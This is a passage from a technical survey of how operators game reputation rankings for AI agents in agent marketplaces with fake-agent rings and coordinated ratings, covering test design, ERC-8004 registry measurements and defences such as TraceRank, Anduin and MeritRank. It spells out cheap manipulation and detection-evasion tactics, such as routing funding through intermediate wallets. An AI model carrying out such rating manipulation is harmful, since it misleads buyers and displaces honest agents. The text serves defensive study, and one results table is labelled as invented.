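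The two attacks otherwise have to match in the number of calls among the fakes, the number of calls to outsiders, which hubs receive them, the edge weights, and the amount and quality of the fakes' public content. The share of blind edges has to match too, because under projection a blind edge between domains passes more reputation than one with medical text. Each pair should run on the same honest graph.

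Plain PageRank provides a check on this design. It ignores topics, so if the budgets match, the candidate must get the same reputation from finance helpers as from medical ones. Any difference means the set-up is wrong.

It also allows a numerical prediction. Suppose the nine helpers call only the candidate, the candidate calls each of them equally, and all the texts are medical. Let c be the cosine between the helpers' domain and medicine, and let every fake have starting reputation T. Under projection, without rescaling between rounds, the candidate's medical reputation is:

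0.15T(1 + 9 × 0.85c) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.54T(1 + 7.65c)

| Helpers' domain | Under PageRank | Under projection |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (c = 1) | 4.7T | 4.7T |
| Closely related to medicine (c = 0.60) | 4.7T | 3.0T |
| Less closely related (c = 0.25) | 4.7T | 1.6T |
| Unrelated (c = 0) | 4.7T | 0.5T |

The values 0.25 and 0.60 are the ends of the range that Seliuchenko measured between real domains. Over that range, finance helpers should be worth between a third and two thirds as much as medical ones. A tester should therefore use several pairs of domains and check whether the candidate's reputation rises with the similarity between the domains. The same-domain half of the prediction is older than agent rankings. *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2011), a study of coordinated attacks on PageRank, suggested that topic-sensitive rankings may remain open to attackers who count as relevant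 to the query.

The control condition should contain the same ten fakes with their profiles but without any calls. A medical profile alone gives an agent some standing in medical searches, and the tester needs to subtract that head start to find the effect of the calls. Researchers can't insert fakes into a live registry, so they can only approximate this comparison there, as Xiong and colleagues did when they recomputed agents' scores without the suspicious ratings.

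Finally, the tester should swap the domains and promote a finance candidate, first with medical helpers and then with finance helpers. Averaging the results of the two versions keeps a peculiarity of one domain, such as unusually uniform medical texts, from being mistaken for an effect of whether the helpers and the candidate share a domain.

### Measuring what the attacker gains and who loses

The main result should be the candidate's rank for medical queries, first with the helpers silent and then with them active. *Leaders in Social Networks, the Delicious Case*, a 2011 paper on ranking users of a bookmarking site, plots a similar comparison, with each user's original rank on one axis and the rank after adding fake followers on the other. A point far from the diagonal represents a successful manipulation.

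The total change in scores across all agents is a poor substitute for measuring the attackers' own gain. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) discusses a known limit on how much changed links can alter the total of PageRank scores over all pages, and points out that this limit doesn't relate to the gain of the pages involved. A small total change can still put one fake agent in the top five.

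Measuring the gain at several budgets helps, because an attack may have no effect below a certain size. *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) increased the fakes' share of a network from 0 to 67 percent. Fakes that each linked to a single peer gained the attacker nothing. When all the fakes linked to each other and to the attacker, the group ranked on average 12 percent higher than it deserved. A tester can also look for the attack that reaches a given rank on the smallest budget, as Ramji and colleagues did for payments.

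The second result is the number of honest agents in each domain that lose their places. For every query, the tester compares the top five with and without the attack and lists the honest medical agents that dropped out. P@5 is still useful if fakes always count as errors and the tester reports it by domain. Each domain also needs more than six agents. With 50 or more honest medical agents competing for five places, a fake has to overtake many of them to reach the top five.

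Defences can harm honest agents too, so testers should repeat the same counts with the defence on and no attack under way. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, ranked simulated authors by the lowest of several reputation signals. Fake networks lost rank at all but small attack intensities, but rank also reflected quality less accurately among honest accounts. *ReputationChain* (2026), which tests a reputation system for supply chains, includes a suitable measure, the share of honest participants whose score ends below the trust threshold.

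### Repeating the test and adding baselines

Running the ranking again on the same graph adds no information, because the scores converge to the same values. Each repetition needs a new graph with new honest agents, profiles and calls. In TrustFlow's test, the standard error was at least 2.7 points. Thirty independent graphs with ten queries each would reduce it to about 0.5 points, small enough to detect a 4-point fall.

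*ReputationChain* and Zhang et al. both repeated their simulations 30 times and gave every method the same sequence of events in each repetition. Some graphs are easier to attack than others, and comparing methods on the same graph removes that source of noise. Thirty graphs are still too few to show that an attack never works, because its true success rate could be as high as 10 percent even if the candidate reaches the top five in none of them.

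A test also needs baselines that show what the ranking contributes. Zhang and colleagues used random choice of provider as a baseline. In a separate test with a single topic and no migration between topics, malicious agents succeeded 14.1 percent of the time under random choice and 3.9 percent under a PageRank-like ranking that started from trusted agents. When the same kind of ranking gave everyone an equal start, they succeeded 23.0 percent of the time, so buyers would have done better choosing at random. These figures can't be used with the paper's cross-topic results to compare the two kinds of attack, because the conditions differed in several other ways.

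For topic-weighted rankings, the important baseline is the same ranking with all edges removed. No pattern of calls can manipulate this baseline, so it will pass any test of resistance to rings. If the full ranking is equally resistant but no more accurate, using the graph has not improved it.

### Letting the attacker adapt

A fixed attack shows only whether the ranking resists that attack. TrustFlow's finance pair sent most of its calls to hubs, which lowers the pair's score under PageRank. An operator who saw the low score would stop making those calls, so the test should let the attacker see its scores and change its calls in response.

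A simple search could cover five retained shares, three ring shapes (a loop, a star, or everyone calling everyone), three proportions of blind edges and two profile styles. That makes 90 combinations, or 2,700 runs on 30 graphs. Seliuchenko estimates that ranking 100,000 agents takes about five seconds on one processor core, so even at that size the search would take under four hours. The tester should repeat it for each ranking, since the best attack on PageRank may work badly against a topic gate. Picking the best of 90 noisy results exaggerates its success, so the tester should choose the attack on half the graphs and measure it on the other half. Prost plans a more ambitious version in which attack strategies evolve during a simulation.

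*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* shows how much adaptation can matter. The paper uses records of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and a system that picks an agent for each skill, partly on evidence from related skills. The attacker had a perfect record in note-taking and no record in phone tasks. Routing regret, the gap between the true competence of the best available agent and that of the chosen agent, rose from 0 to 0.94. One fabricated note-taking task was enough, because an agent without a phone record inherited its note-taking score.

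A rule against borrowing evidence for agents that had never tried a phone task brought the regret back to 0. A fixed test would have ended there. The researchers then let the attacker deliberately fail one phone task, which satisfied the rule. With evidence from note-taking counting a tenth as much as direct evidence, B perfect note-taking tasks now give the attacker a phone score of:

0.1B / (0.1B + 1)

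With 64 such tasks, the score was 0.86 and the attacker won again. With two failed phone tasks, it dropped to 0.76 and the attacker lost. The rule therefore increased what the attack needs from one fabricated task to 64 and a deliberate failure. This is more useful to know than that the attack first succeeded or that the rule then seemed to stop it.

### A template for the results

The table below is a template, and **all its numbers are invented** to show how to read such a result. The example has one medical candidate, nine helpers and 60 honest medical agents, with results averaged over 30 graphs. Quality is the true competence of the top five agents on a scale from 0 to 1, and arrows compare silent helpers with active ones.

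| Ranking | Helpers' domain | Candidate's rank for medical queries | Queries with the candidate in the top five | Honest medical agents pushed out, per 100 queries | Quality of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Finance | 52 → 4 | 61% | 55 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| PageRank | Medicine | 52 → 4 | 61% | 55 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Topic gate | Finance | 50 → 19 | 8% | 7 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| Topic gate | Medicine | 50 → 4 | 63% | 58 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
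| Profiles only, no edges | Finance | 47 → 47 | 0% | 0 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Profiles only, no edges | Medicine | 47 → 47 | 0% | 0 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

The two PageRank rows agree, which confirms that the budgets match. In this example, the gate stops most of the cross-domain attack and none of the same-domain one. A real table should also give a confidence interval for each figure and a second set of rows for the best attack the search found.

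In the PageRank rows, the candidate takes 61 places per 100 queries, 55 from honest medical agents and six from agents in the wrong domain. TrustFlow's P@5 would count all 61 as correct and show an improvement of 1.2 points. The ranking without edges has perfect resistance, but its top five are worse than those of either other ranking under attack. A marketplace with these results would therefore still do better to use the graph.

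## Finding rings in a live agent registry

Unlike a tester running a simulation, a defender of a live registry doesn't know which agents are fake and has to infer it from traces that the operators leave. In the largest attempt so far, Xiong and colleagues studied ERC-8004, whose contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. ERC-8004 consists of an identity registry, where anyone can list an agent, a reputation registry, where anyone can rate one, and a planned validation registry for evidence of completed work. The study covered Ethereum and two networks with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. It found no validation registry running on any of the three, so buyers had only the ratings to judge an agent by.

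By then the three chains had 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. The reviewers are wallets, which don't have to be agents.

### Moving a score for a few cents

A rating is a number with two free-text tags. The contract's own summary is the plain average of whichever ratings the caller selects, and a rating can be any number up to 10³⁸ in either direction. One rating is therefore enough to move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with average m, the rating that changes the average to τ is:

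(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

A service that reads the registry can ignore numbers outside the range from 0 to 100, but this adds little to the cost of an attack. An attacker would then need 171 ratings of zero to pull one agent's score below 90, which would cost $0.46 at the median fee on Base. Most agents have only a handful of ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating moves the median agent's score across 90, at a median cost of $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. The amount at stake is typically small too. Among agents on Base with payments that the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack.

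The contract's only rule against self-promotion stops an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, but they can get around this by using a new wallet. The standard also warns against averaging everyone's ratings and relies on callers to choose reviewers they trust, but the services meant to assess reviewers didn't exist yet.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new wallet can't do anything until someone sends it some of the network's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues used this first payment to look for shared operators. They drew an arrow from A to B if A was the first to fund reviewer B, then followed the arrows back to a root. If A funded reviewer B and B funded reviewer C, then B and C belong to the same group. The rule also works across chains, so a wallet that funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base links the two. The researchers excluded funders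 that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), since these are often shared infrastructure.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

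The last row counts agents left with no ratings, and it is not separate evidence of manipulation because any mistake in the flags carries over to it. Agents on Base have about four ratings each, and if 92.6 percent of ratings were flagged at random, an agent with four would lose all of them 74 percent of the time.

Ethereum also differs from the other two chains in how many ratings its flagged reviewers wrote, which the percentages of reviewers don't show. Flagged reviewers on Ethereum wrote about 3 ratings each, compared with 11 for the others. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviewers wrote 630 each and the others 35. Low activity is consistent with a ring of throwaway wallets, but also with ordinary people who happen to share a funder.

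Xiong and colleagues say the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior". *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to limit what they risk on unknown sellers, describes the same reviewers as taking part in "candidate coordinated campaigns". The second description is closer to what the method can establish. The funding links also don't show who owns the rated agents, since they connect reviewers only to each other.

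### Why removing the ratings moves scores in different directions

Removing flagged reviewers' ratings lowers an agent's average if those ratings were higher than the rest, and raises it if they were lower. The comparison requires an agent to have ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, as 11 percent of rated agents do on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 9 percent on Base.

On Ethereum, the median score among these agents fell by 11.0 points. Flagged reviewers there mostly boosted agents that a buyer might choose. Of the 164 agents in the comparison, 144 had a valid file and a declared service, and the median score of those 144 fell by 15.9 points.

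On BNB Smart Chain, the median rose by 9.1 points. Most ratings on that chain lie between 70 and 80, and many come from automated reviewers that gave large numbers of agents a 70. A 70 is an improvement for an agent without ratings, but it lowers the average of an agent with higher ones. For example, an agent with one 90 from an unflagged reviewer and two automated 70s averages 77, and removing the 70s returns it to 90. The rise is therefore not evidence that anyone was trying to harm these agents.

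The rise on Base is much less certain. The paper's main text gives a median of 9.0 points, while a table in its appendix gives 0.2 points, with a mean of 5.2. The appendix is the better guide, because its other figures match the 86.8 percent in the abstract. (For the other two chains, the main text gives a fall of 7.0 and a rise of 10.3, so the direction is the same.)

Incompatible scales probably cause part of the movement on Base. Reviewers there submitted 957 ratings with the tag "miner-vouch", all with the value 1, which apparently means "yes" but counts as 1 out of 100 in an average. An agent with three ratings of 90 and one such vouch has an average of 68, and deleting the vouch raises it by 22 points.

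### Repeated targeting and sweeps

Two ratios describe how a group behaves. One is the number of different agents it rated divided by its number of ratings. The other is the share of its ratings that repeat an earlier rating of the same agent by the same wallet. A group that concentrates on a few targets scores low on the first ratio and high on the second, while a group that sweeps through a long list does the reverse. Xiong and colleagues describe one group from each chain:

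| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wallets | 9 | 20 | 80 |
| Ratings | 90 | 21,863 | 800 |
| Agents rated | 3 in total | 312 in total | 10 per wallet |
| Ratings per wallet for each agent it rated | 3.3 | About 8 | 1 |
| Most common score | 100 (89% of ratings) | 70 (73%) | 100 (all) |

In the Ethereum group, every wallet rated all three agents, usually several times. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for this, and the operator presumably had an interest in the agents. The tags varied a lot, so searching only for repeated tags would have missed the group.

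The group on BNB Smart Chain posted roughly three quarters of all ratings on that chain, including 6,295 in its busiest 24 hours, or more than four a minute. It also rated the same agents repeatedly, though it covered many more of them.

On Base, each of the 80 wallets gave ten agents a score of 100 in ten consecutive transactions, and 79 of them never made another transaction. Before that, 56 of the wallets had made exactly eight transactions. One operator had funded all 80 through a smart contract. The method behind the headline percentages skips contract funders, so it would miss this group, one of the most obvious in the study. The researchers found it by looking up who had triggered the contract's payments, which worked for 155 of the 157 reviewers that contracts had funded.

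### Do the groups stay within a domain?

The study's appendices break down the effect of flagged ratings by the quality of the rated agent and by the evidence attached to each rating, but not by the agent's function. Xiong and colleagues sorted agents by function, using the descriptions in their registration files, but didn't combine this classification with the flagged groups.

Together, flagged reviewers rated 96 percent of the agents with ratings on Base, so they must cover nearly every function. A single group could still rate only security agents, for example. Reviewer wallets have no profiles, so a group's domain can be inferred only from the agents it rates.

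This test could be run on the data the researchers already have, and Base would be the best place for it. On BNB Smart Chain, 91 percent of agents with a usable description claim to do trading, so 83 percent of randomly chosen pairs would match and almost any group would seem to stay in one domain. On Base, only 12 percent of such agents claim to do trading, so a group that rated only trading agents would stand out. Only 42 percent of agents on Base have a usable description, so the test would leave out the rest.

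### Exchange wallets and separated funding

Shared funding can expose a same-domain ring, because the link between its members is visible whatever they write.

The method can also flag innocent people, because they share funders too. Anyone who buys cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraws it to a new wallet has the exchange as first funder. If all 618 reviewers on Ethereum were independent, but five exchange wallets had each funded a tenth of them, the method would flag half of the reviewers as five large groups. Excluding smart contracts doesn't prevent this, because exchanges usually pay out from ordinary wallets, and Xiong and colleagues describe no separate filter for exchanges.

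The researchers' own results suggest that some flagged ratings may be false positives. On Base, 770 ratings claim to include proof of payment, and the method flags 713 of them (92.6 percent), the same share as among ratings without any evidence. The researchers conclude that the proofs are worthless because nobody verifies them. But 669 of the 770 cite a code from an x402 payment, and according to another appendix these codes lead to real payments. At least 612 of the flagged ratings must therefore cite a real payment. The operators may have paid their own agents or copied the codes from other people's payments. Many of these reviewers may also have been real customers whose wallets had been set up by the same platform.

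Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) handled the same problem more carefully in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a study of x402 payments. They point out that a platform holding its customers' money looks like a ring of fake payers, because in both cases one funder supplies many wallets. They therefore counted a funder only if nearly all the wallets it funded belonged to one group that paid a single recipient, which rules out exchanges. They also looked for a second sign of coordination in each cluster, such as money returning to the funder or most wallets starting on the same day. By their count, 85.0 percent of 136.7 million payments on Base stayed within a single wallet or a linked cluster. The figure falls to 72.4 percent if clusters with no second sign are assumed not to be coordinated.

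The ERC-8004 study gives no such range, but its examples show stronger evidence for BNB Smart Chain than for Ethereum. On BNB Smart Chain, the group of 20 wallets wrote 77 percent of flagged ratings, so the conclusion that coordinated reviewers dominate that chain hardly depends on the other flags. On Ethereum, the group of nine wrote 7 percent of flagged ratings, and the figure of 73.5 percent of reviewers depends much more on shared funding alone.

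Research on airdrops, in which crypto projects give free tokens to early users, supports requiring a second sign. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) argues that it is hard to be sure an account is a Sybil without similar sequences of activity and regular transfer patterns. It criticises projects that disqualified addresses just because they were on another project's list. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) reports precision and recall above 0.9 for a model that combines many features, including when a wallet was first funded and when it made its first transaction. Simpler models flagged too many honest users.

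A careful operator can also avoid the link. In Xiong and colleagues' graph, arrows lead only to reviewers. If an operator funds each reviewer through a separate intermediate wallet, every reviewer has a different root, and the operator makes only one extra transfer per reviewer. The paper doesn't test for this.

Funding wallets through exchange withdrawals can also hide the link between them. In Ling and colleagues' data, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, a fifth of all the payments in the study. Their first funds came from two exchange wallets, so a search for shared funders would have mixed them up with other customers of those exchanges. Ling and colleagues classified the payments as fictitious only because each wallet was paying itself. The three wallets also stopped within the same two seconds, a separate sign that they belonged together.

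A defender who counts exchange wallets as funders will flag honest customers, but ignoring those wallets gives ring operators an easy way to hide. Timing and repeated templates can only partly solve this problem.

### Later counts and agent social networks

The registry has kept growing. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registered agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 chains on 3 August 2026. Base had 418,959 of the ratings, more than three times as many as Xiong and colleagues found there in May. But the count for BNB Smart Chain fell from 29,444 ratings to 11,705. The two studies probably count differently, so the growth on Base is only approximate. Jin and colleagues didn't test for Sybil identities, so the additional ratings could come from more customers or more automated sweeps.

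Coordination also occurs on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same post 2,411 times under 136 agent names. The post was a command to create units of a crypto token, and its copies averaged a score of only 1.3, so this was probably not an attempt to gain reputation. The study also found 160 pairs of agents that were active at closely matching times. Exact copies are easy to find, but counting them mostly misses operators who have a language model rewrite each post.

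Moltbook could help answer the question that ERC-8004 leaves open, because its posts belong to topic communities. *MoltGraph* (2026) is a dataset for detecting coordinated agents on Moltbook, and its attacker model includes agents that upvote a target and spread it across several communities. Researchers could use such data to compare groups that stay in one community with groups that spread across several.

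### What the ratings imply for a graph ranking

These measurements show that coordinated rating is cheap and probably common. They don't measure how much it would change a reputation graph's ranking, because ERC-8004's summary averages the selected ratings with equal weight, whoever wrote them. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Ling and colleagues computed a ranking that weights reviewers by their own reputation.

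Suppose the 80 wallets from the sweep on Base all gave the same ten agents a rating of 100, and nobody else rated those agents. If the score is an average of ratings, each agent gets 100. Under plain PageRank, a wallet that nobody rates has a reputation of 0.15T, where T is the average reputation, and passes on 0.85 of that, divided among the ten agents. The 80 wallets add 80 × 0.85 × 0.15T/10 = 1.02T to each agent, which makes its reputation slightly better than average. If only trusted agents start with reputation, the wallets add nothing.

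An operator facing a graph ranking would also behave differently. The reviewers in the sweep gave ratings and then disappeared, which is enough when the ranking uses an average. To get a closed ring's gain of 6.7 under PageRank, the operator would register the reviewers as agents and have them rate each other. On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, so five agents could all rate each other for around five cents, plus registration fees.

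## Making same-domain influence costly

Detection misses careful operators, and on a low-fee network a small ring costs only a few cents. A defender can also change the ranking so that fake influence is expensive, or so that a ring gains little even if it goes undetected. These changes matter most for same-domain rings, because topic gates don't block them.

### Giving paid calls more weight

TrustFlow gives payment-backed edges a weight of 3 and blind edges a weight of 0.3. Seliuchenko concludes that an attacker needs about ten blind calls to match one paid interaction. But TrustFlow rescales each sender's weights, so this ratio holds only between edges from the same sender.

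TrustFlow's weighting helps against rings that attract honest customers with free trials. Suppose honest agents make one free, unreadable call to a ring for every nine paid calls to each other. If all calls count equally, the ring receives 10 percent of their outgoing weight. With the weighting, it receives 0.3/27.3, or 1.1 percent. For a closed ring of five fakes among 100 agents under PageRank, the weighting cuts the ring's share of all reputation from 39 to 11 percent.

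However, a ring can pay itself, and its operator loses only the transaction fees. A ring that makes 55 percent of its calls to its own members and 45 percent to hubs has a gain of 1.9 when all calls count equally. If the operator pays for the internal calls but not the calls to hubs, the retained share rises from 0.55 to (0.55 × 3)/(0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 0.3) = 0.92, and the gain rises to 4.7. Payment weighting therefore lets the operator spam hubs while giving up much less reputation. It also penalizes honest agents that provide free services, because their customers' calls count for less.

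### TraceRank: who is paying?

TraceRank, Shi and Joo's payment-based ranking, gives starting reputation only to wallets with a good record elsewhere, which might come from trading results, social accounts or contributions to known projects. A service's reputation is its own starting reputation plus α times the weighted average reputation of its payers, so a ring of new wallets, which all start at zero, stays at zero however much its members pay each other.

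The weak point is a wallet that has reputation, because that reputation counts in full for every service the wallet pays. If an honest service's customers have an average reputation of 40, the service scores 0.85 × 40 = 34. A fake service whose only payment is one cent from a wallet with a reputation of 60 scores 0.85 × 60 = 51. The same wallet can do this for a thousand fake services, so an operator needs to buy, hijack or build up only one good wallet.

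Worthless wallets can also lower an honest service's average by paying it, and splitting the payments makes this cheaper. TraceRank weights each payment by the logarithm of one plus its dollar value, then adds the weights together. One $100 payment has a weight of 4.6, while a hundred $1 payments have a combined weight of 69. If 50 reputable customers have each paid a service $100, an attacker can match their total weight with 333 recent $1 payments from worthless wallets, which halves the reputation the service earns from that $5,000 of real business.

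Adding up each payer's payments before taking the logarithm would remove the advantage of splitting payments from one wallet, but not the advantage of splitting them across many wallets. Shi and Joo report no experiments, so there are no measurements of TraceRank's accuracy or the cost of attacking it.

### Anduin: following money from the buyer

Anduin, the rating system that Ramji and colleagues propose, needs no outside reputation data. It starts from a particular buyer's known providers, which are those the buyer has already paid. It then finds those providers' other customers and the other providers those customers have paid. A provider the buyer has never used gets a score only if a path of these payments leads to it.

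The score treats payments as pipes, each as wide as the amount paid, and asks how much could flow from the buyer to the new provider. In the paper's small example, the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 to the known provider and $8 to a new one. A second customer has paid each of them $1. Anduin can score the new provider in three ways:

- **Maximum flow** gives 4. The two customers could carry 9 between them, but the buyer's own pipe is only 4 wide.
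- **The sum** gives 5. It treats each customer separately, so the first carries 4 (the buyer's limit) and the second carries 1.
- **Amplified flow** gives 8. It multiplies the width of the buyer's pipe by the number of customers that the two providers share, here two, and then computes the maximum flow.

The last two scores increase when customers agree, whereas agreement has little effect on plain maximum flow. Many providers therefore tie under maximum flow, and 78 percent of buyers in the trial had such ties.

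### Why a fake provider has to spend money

Suppose an attacker creates a fake provider and any number of fake buyers. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake provider's score can't exceed the amount, m, that the attacker pays to honest providers. The argument for maximum flow has four steps:

1. Flow reaches the fake provider only through buyers who have paid it. By assumption, no honest buyer has, so all of them belong to the attacker.
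2. Flow reaches a fake buyer only from the real buyer's known providers. Each of these pipes is as wide as the amount the fake buyer paid that known provider.
3. By assumption, the attacker controls none of the known providers, so the attacker has really handed over this money.
4. All flow to the fake provider passes through these pipes, so the score can't exceed their combined width, which is at most m.

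If the fake buyers pay $3 to known providers and then "pay" the fake provider a million dollars, the fake provider's score is still at most 3. The other two scores have the same limit, because neither increases the capacity between known providers and fake buyers. Under maximum flow, the score also can't exceed what the real buyer has spent with known providers, however much the attacker pays.

Anduin thus makes hub spam cost money, because fake buyers have to pay providers that real buyers use. The more customers a provider has, the more buyers each payment can influence. This is true whatever the attacker's own domain is. To reach medical buyers, a finance ring has to pay the providers those buyers use, just as a medical ring does.

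### The trial on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues collected 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. They computed ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 started using an established provider that was new to them. These buyers had an average of 381 candidates to choose from.

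The researchers also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend, including fees of 1.7 cents per payment, to put one fake provider at a given rank for all 813 buyers. They compared Anduin with two simpler ratings. Collaborative filtering counts how many of a known provider's customers have paid the new provider, and the usage rating counts all payments the new provider has received.

| Rating | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
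|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |

Amplified flow predicted buyers' choices about as well as collaborative filtering, but an attacker had to spend 23 times as much to reach first place and 11 times as much to reach the top 25. Ranking by usage is expensive to manipulate only at first place, where an attacker would need about 12.8 million payments to overtake the leading provider.

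Reaching first place for all 813 buyers would cost an attacker $8,259, which is 20 percent of what those buyers had spent, but the cost varies between buyers. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach first place for that buyer alone for $291. Doing so for the 79 biggest buyers would cost $5,490. The other 734 would add $2,769, or less than $4 each.

These prices probably overstate the attacker's loss because the calculation treats payments to honest providers as lost, although the attacker receives data or computing services in return. A medical ring may need the medical services it buys, in which case its influence costs little beyond the fees. A finance ring is less likely to need them, so a same-domain attack may well have a lower net cost.

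The accuracy figures measure whether Anduin predicts what buyers do next, not whether they choose well. Some of the buyers may not be genuine, since the Anduin trial removed only payments from a wallet to itself, and Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base stayed within a single wallet or a linked cluster.

### When Anduin's assumptions fail

An operator can become a known provider by selling the buyer one genuine service for, say, $1. The operator then has 1,000 fake buyers each send $1 to this provider and $1 to a second, fake provider. The operator keeps the money because it controls both sides, and pays about $34 in fees for the 2,000 payments. The second provider now scores 1,000 under the sum and amplified flow, but only 1 under maximum flow, because the buyer's own $1 payment limits the flow.

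The assumption that no honest customer has paid the fake provider is just as important. Ramji and colleagues justify it by saying such a payment would reflect genuine service. But amplified flow lets an operator multiply the effect of one honest customer. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4, and one honest customer has paid $20 to that provider and $20 to the fake one. The fake provider's score is 4. Four fake buyers then pay one cent to each of the two providers, which costs the operator 18 cents, mostly in fees. The providers now share five customers, so the buyer's pipe widens to $20 and the fake provider's score rises to 20.

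One possible fix is to count a shared customer only if that customer has paid the known provider at least as much as the buyer has. Each extra fake buyer would then cost $4 and add at most 4 to the score. This would restore the spending limit in the example, though nobody has tested how it affects accuracy. The fix would not help if the attacker controls a known provider. Only maximum flow avoids both failures, and it was much worse at predicting buyers' choices.

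Even when both assumptions hold, one budget can promote several fake providers. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes this as a parallel attack on maximum flow, in which many identities each receive the same score from one honest connection. Anduin computes each provider's score separately, so the same payments from the fake buyers to honest providers can promote five fake providers instead of one. Taking the first five places therefore costs little more than taking first place, apart from extra fees.

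### MeritRank: limiting the benefit without finding the ring

Because some rings will go undetected, MeritRank limits how much they can add to the reputation their operator has earned honestly. In the random-walk version, walks start from a trusted agent and follow edges, and an agent's reputation is the number of times the walks visit it. Nasrulin and colleagues call a ranking Sybil-tolerant if the Sybils' extra reputation, divided by the honestly earned part, stays below a fixed number however many Sybils the operator adds.

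MeritRank gets this limit from three rules. First, it divides the weight of each edge by the total weight of the sender's outgoing edges, as PageRank does, so an agent that links to a hundred fakes splits its reputation among them. Second, every walk has a fixed chance of ending at each step. The main experiments set this chance to 0.4, which corresponds to a damping factor of 0.6. A walk that has reached the operator's honest agent then makes at most 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1.5 further visits to Sybils on average. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the limit is 5.7.

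The third rule reduces an agent's reputation if nearly all walks to it pass through one other agent. This is often true of Sybils, because walks can reach them only through the identity that did the honest work. Halving the reputation of such agents lowers the limit from 1.5 to 0.75. An operator can avoid the penalty by earning honest customers for several members of the ring, but that takes more real work.

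The researchers simulated attacks on data from the forum of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency project, covering 2,057 users over about three years. The attacker was one of the ten most reputable users and added Sybils every week. The first two forms of decay, shorter walks and the penalty for depending on one connection, limited the attacker's gain, but the penalty changed other users' scores less. The researchers measured these changes against scores without decay, so the comparison doesn't show how accurately either version ranked people.

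A fourth rule, reducing the weight of old feedback, made the attack more profitable. An attacker can produce new feedback every week by adding Sybils, while honest users' past work counts for less and less. AgentRank-UC and TraceRank both discount old interactions, and AgentRank-UC's half-life can be as short as a day. Discounting makes sense because a service can get worse, but ranking operators should test whether it also helps rings.

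Shorter walks also disadvantage honest agents far from the trusted one. In a simple chain with a damping factor of 0.6, an agent five steps away gets 13 percent as much reputation as an agent one step away, compared with 52 percent when the damping factor is 0.85.

*Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), a draft internet specification, adapts these ideas to software agents. An agent's score is the product of three numbers: its connection to trusted agents, the consistency of its records, and its number of partners, with full marks for five or more. An agent with no connection to trusted agents therefore scores zero. The connection can be measured with maximum flow or MeritRank. However, the draft's version of MeritRank continues walks with probability 0.85 and leaves out the penalty for depending on one connection, so a ring could add 5.7 times its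 honestly earned reputation instead of 1.5 or 0.75. A ring of six can also get every member full marks for partners, since each can partner with the other five.

### Discounts for shared ownership

Discounting calls between agents with the same owner can remove most of a closed ring's gain, but only if the defender has linked the ring's members to that owner. An operator can get around this by hiding only some of the links. If the defender has linked eight of an operator's ten agents, the other two can still form a closed ring with the full gain of 6.7.

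Honest agents can be discounted by mistake, because customers of the same exchange or hosting platform can look like one owner, as the search for shared funding in ERC-8004 showed. If an honest agent gets 80 percent of its incoming reputation from other customers of its platform, a mistaken discount removes 56 percent of the reputation it earns from calls. The defender should therefore use stronger evidence than a shared funder and let agents contest the link.

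### Negative flags

TrustFlow also lets agents flag others as spam, harmful, malicious or low-quality. A flag subtracts reputation in proportion to the reporter's own. Leaving out credentials from outside the graph, the equation for each domain is:

r = α(Pᵀr − βNᵀr) + (1−α)T

P contains the shares of each agent's calls, N the shares of its flags, and β sets how strongly flags count. In each round, calls can carry forward at most α times the remaining error and flags at most αβ times, so the scores are certain to settle if:

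α(1+β) < 1

With α = 0.85, β has to be below 0.176. Seliuchenko uses 0.15, which makes the left side 0.9775. At that value, reducing the error by a factor of 10,000 takes up to 405 rounds, compared with 57 without flags.

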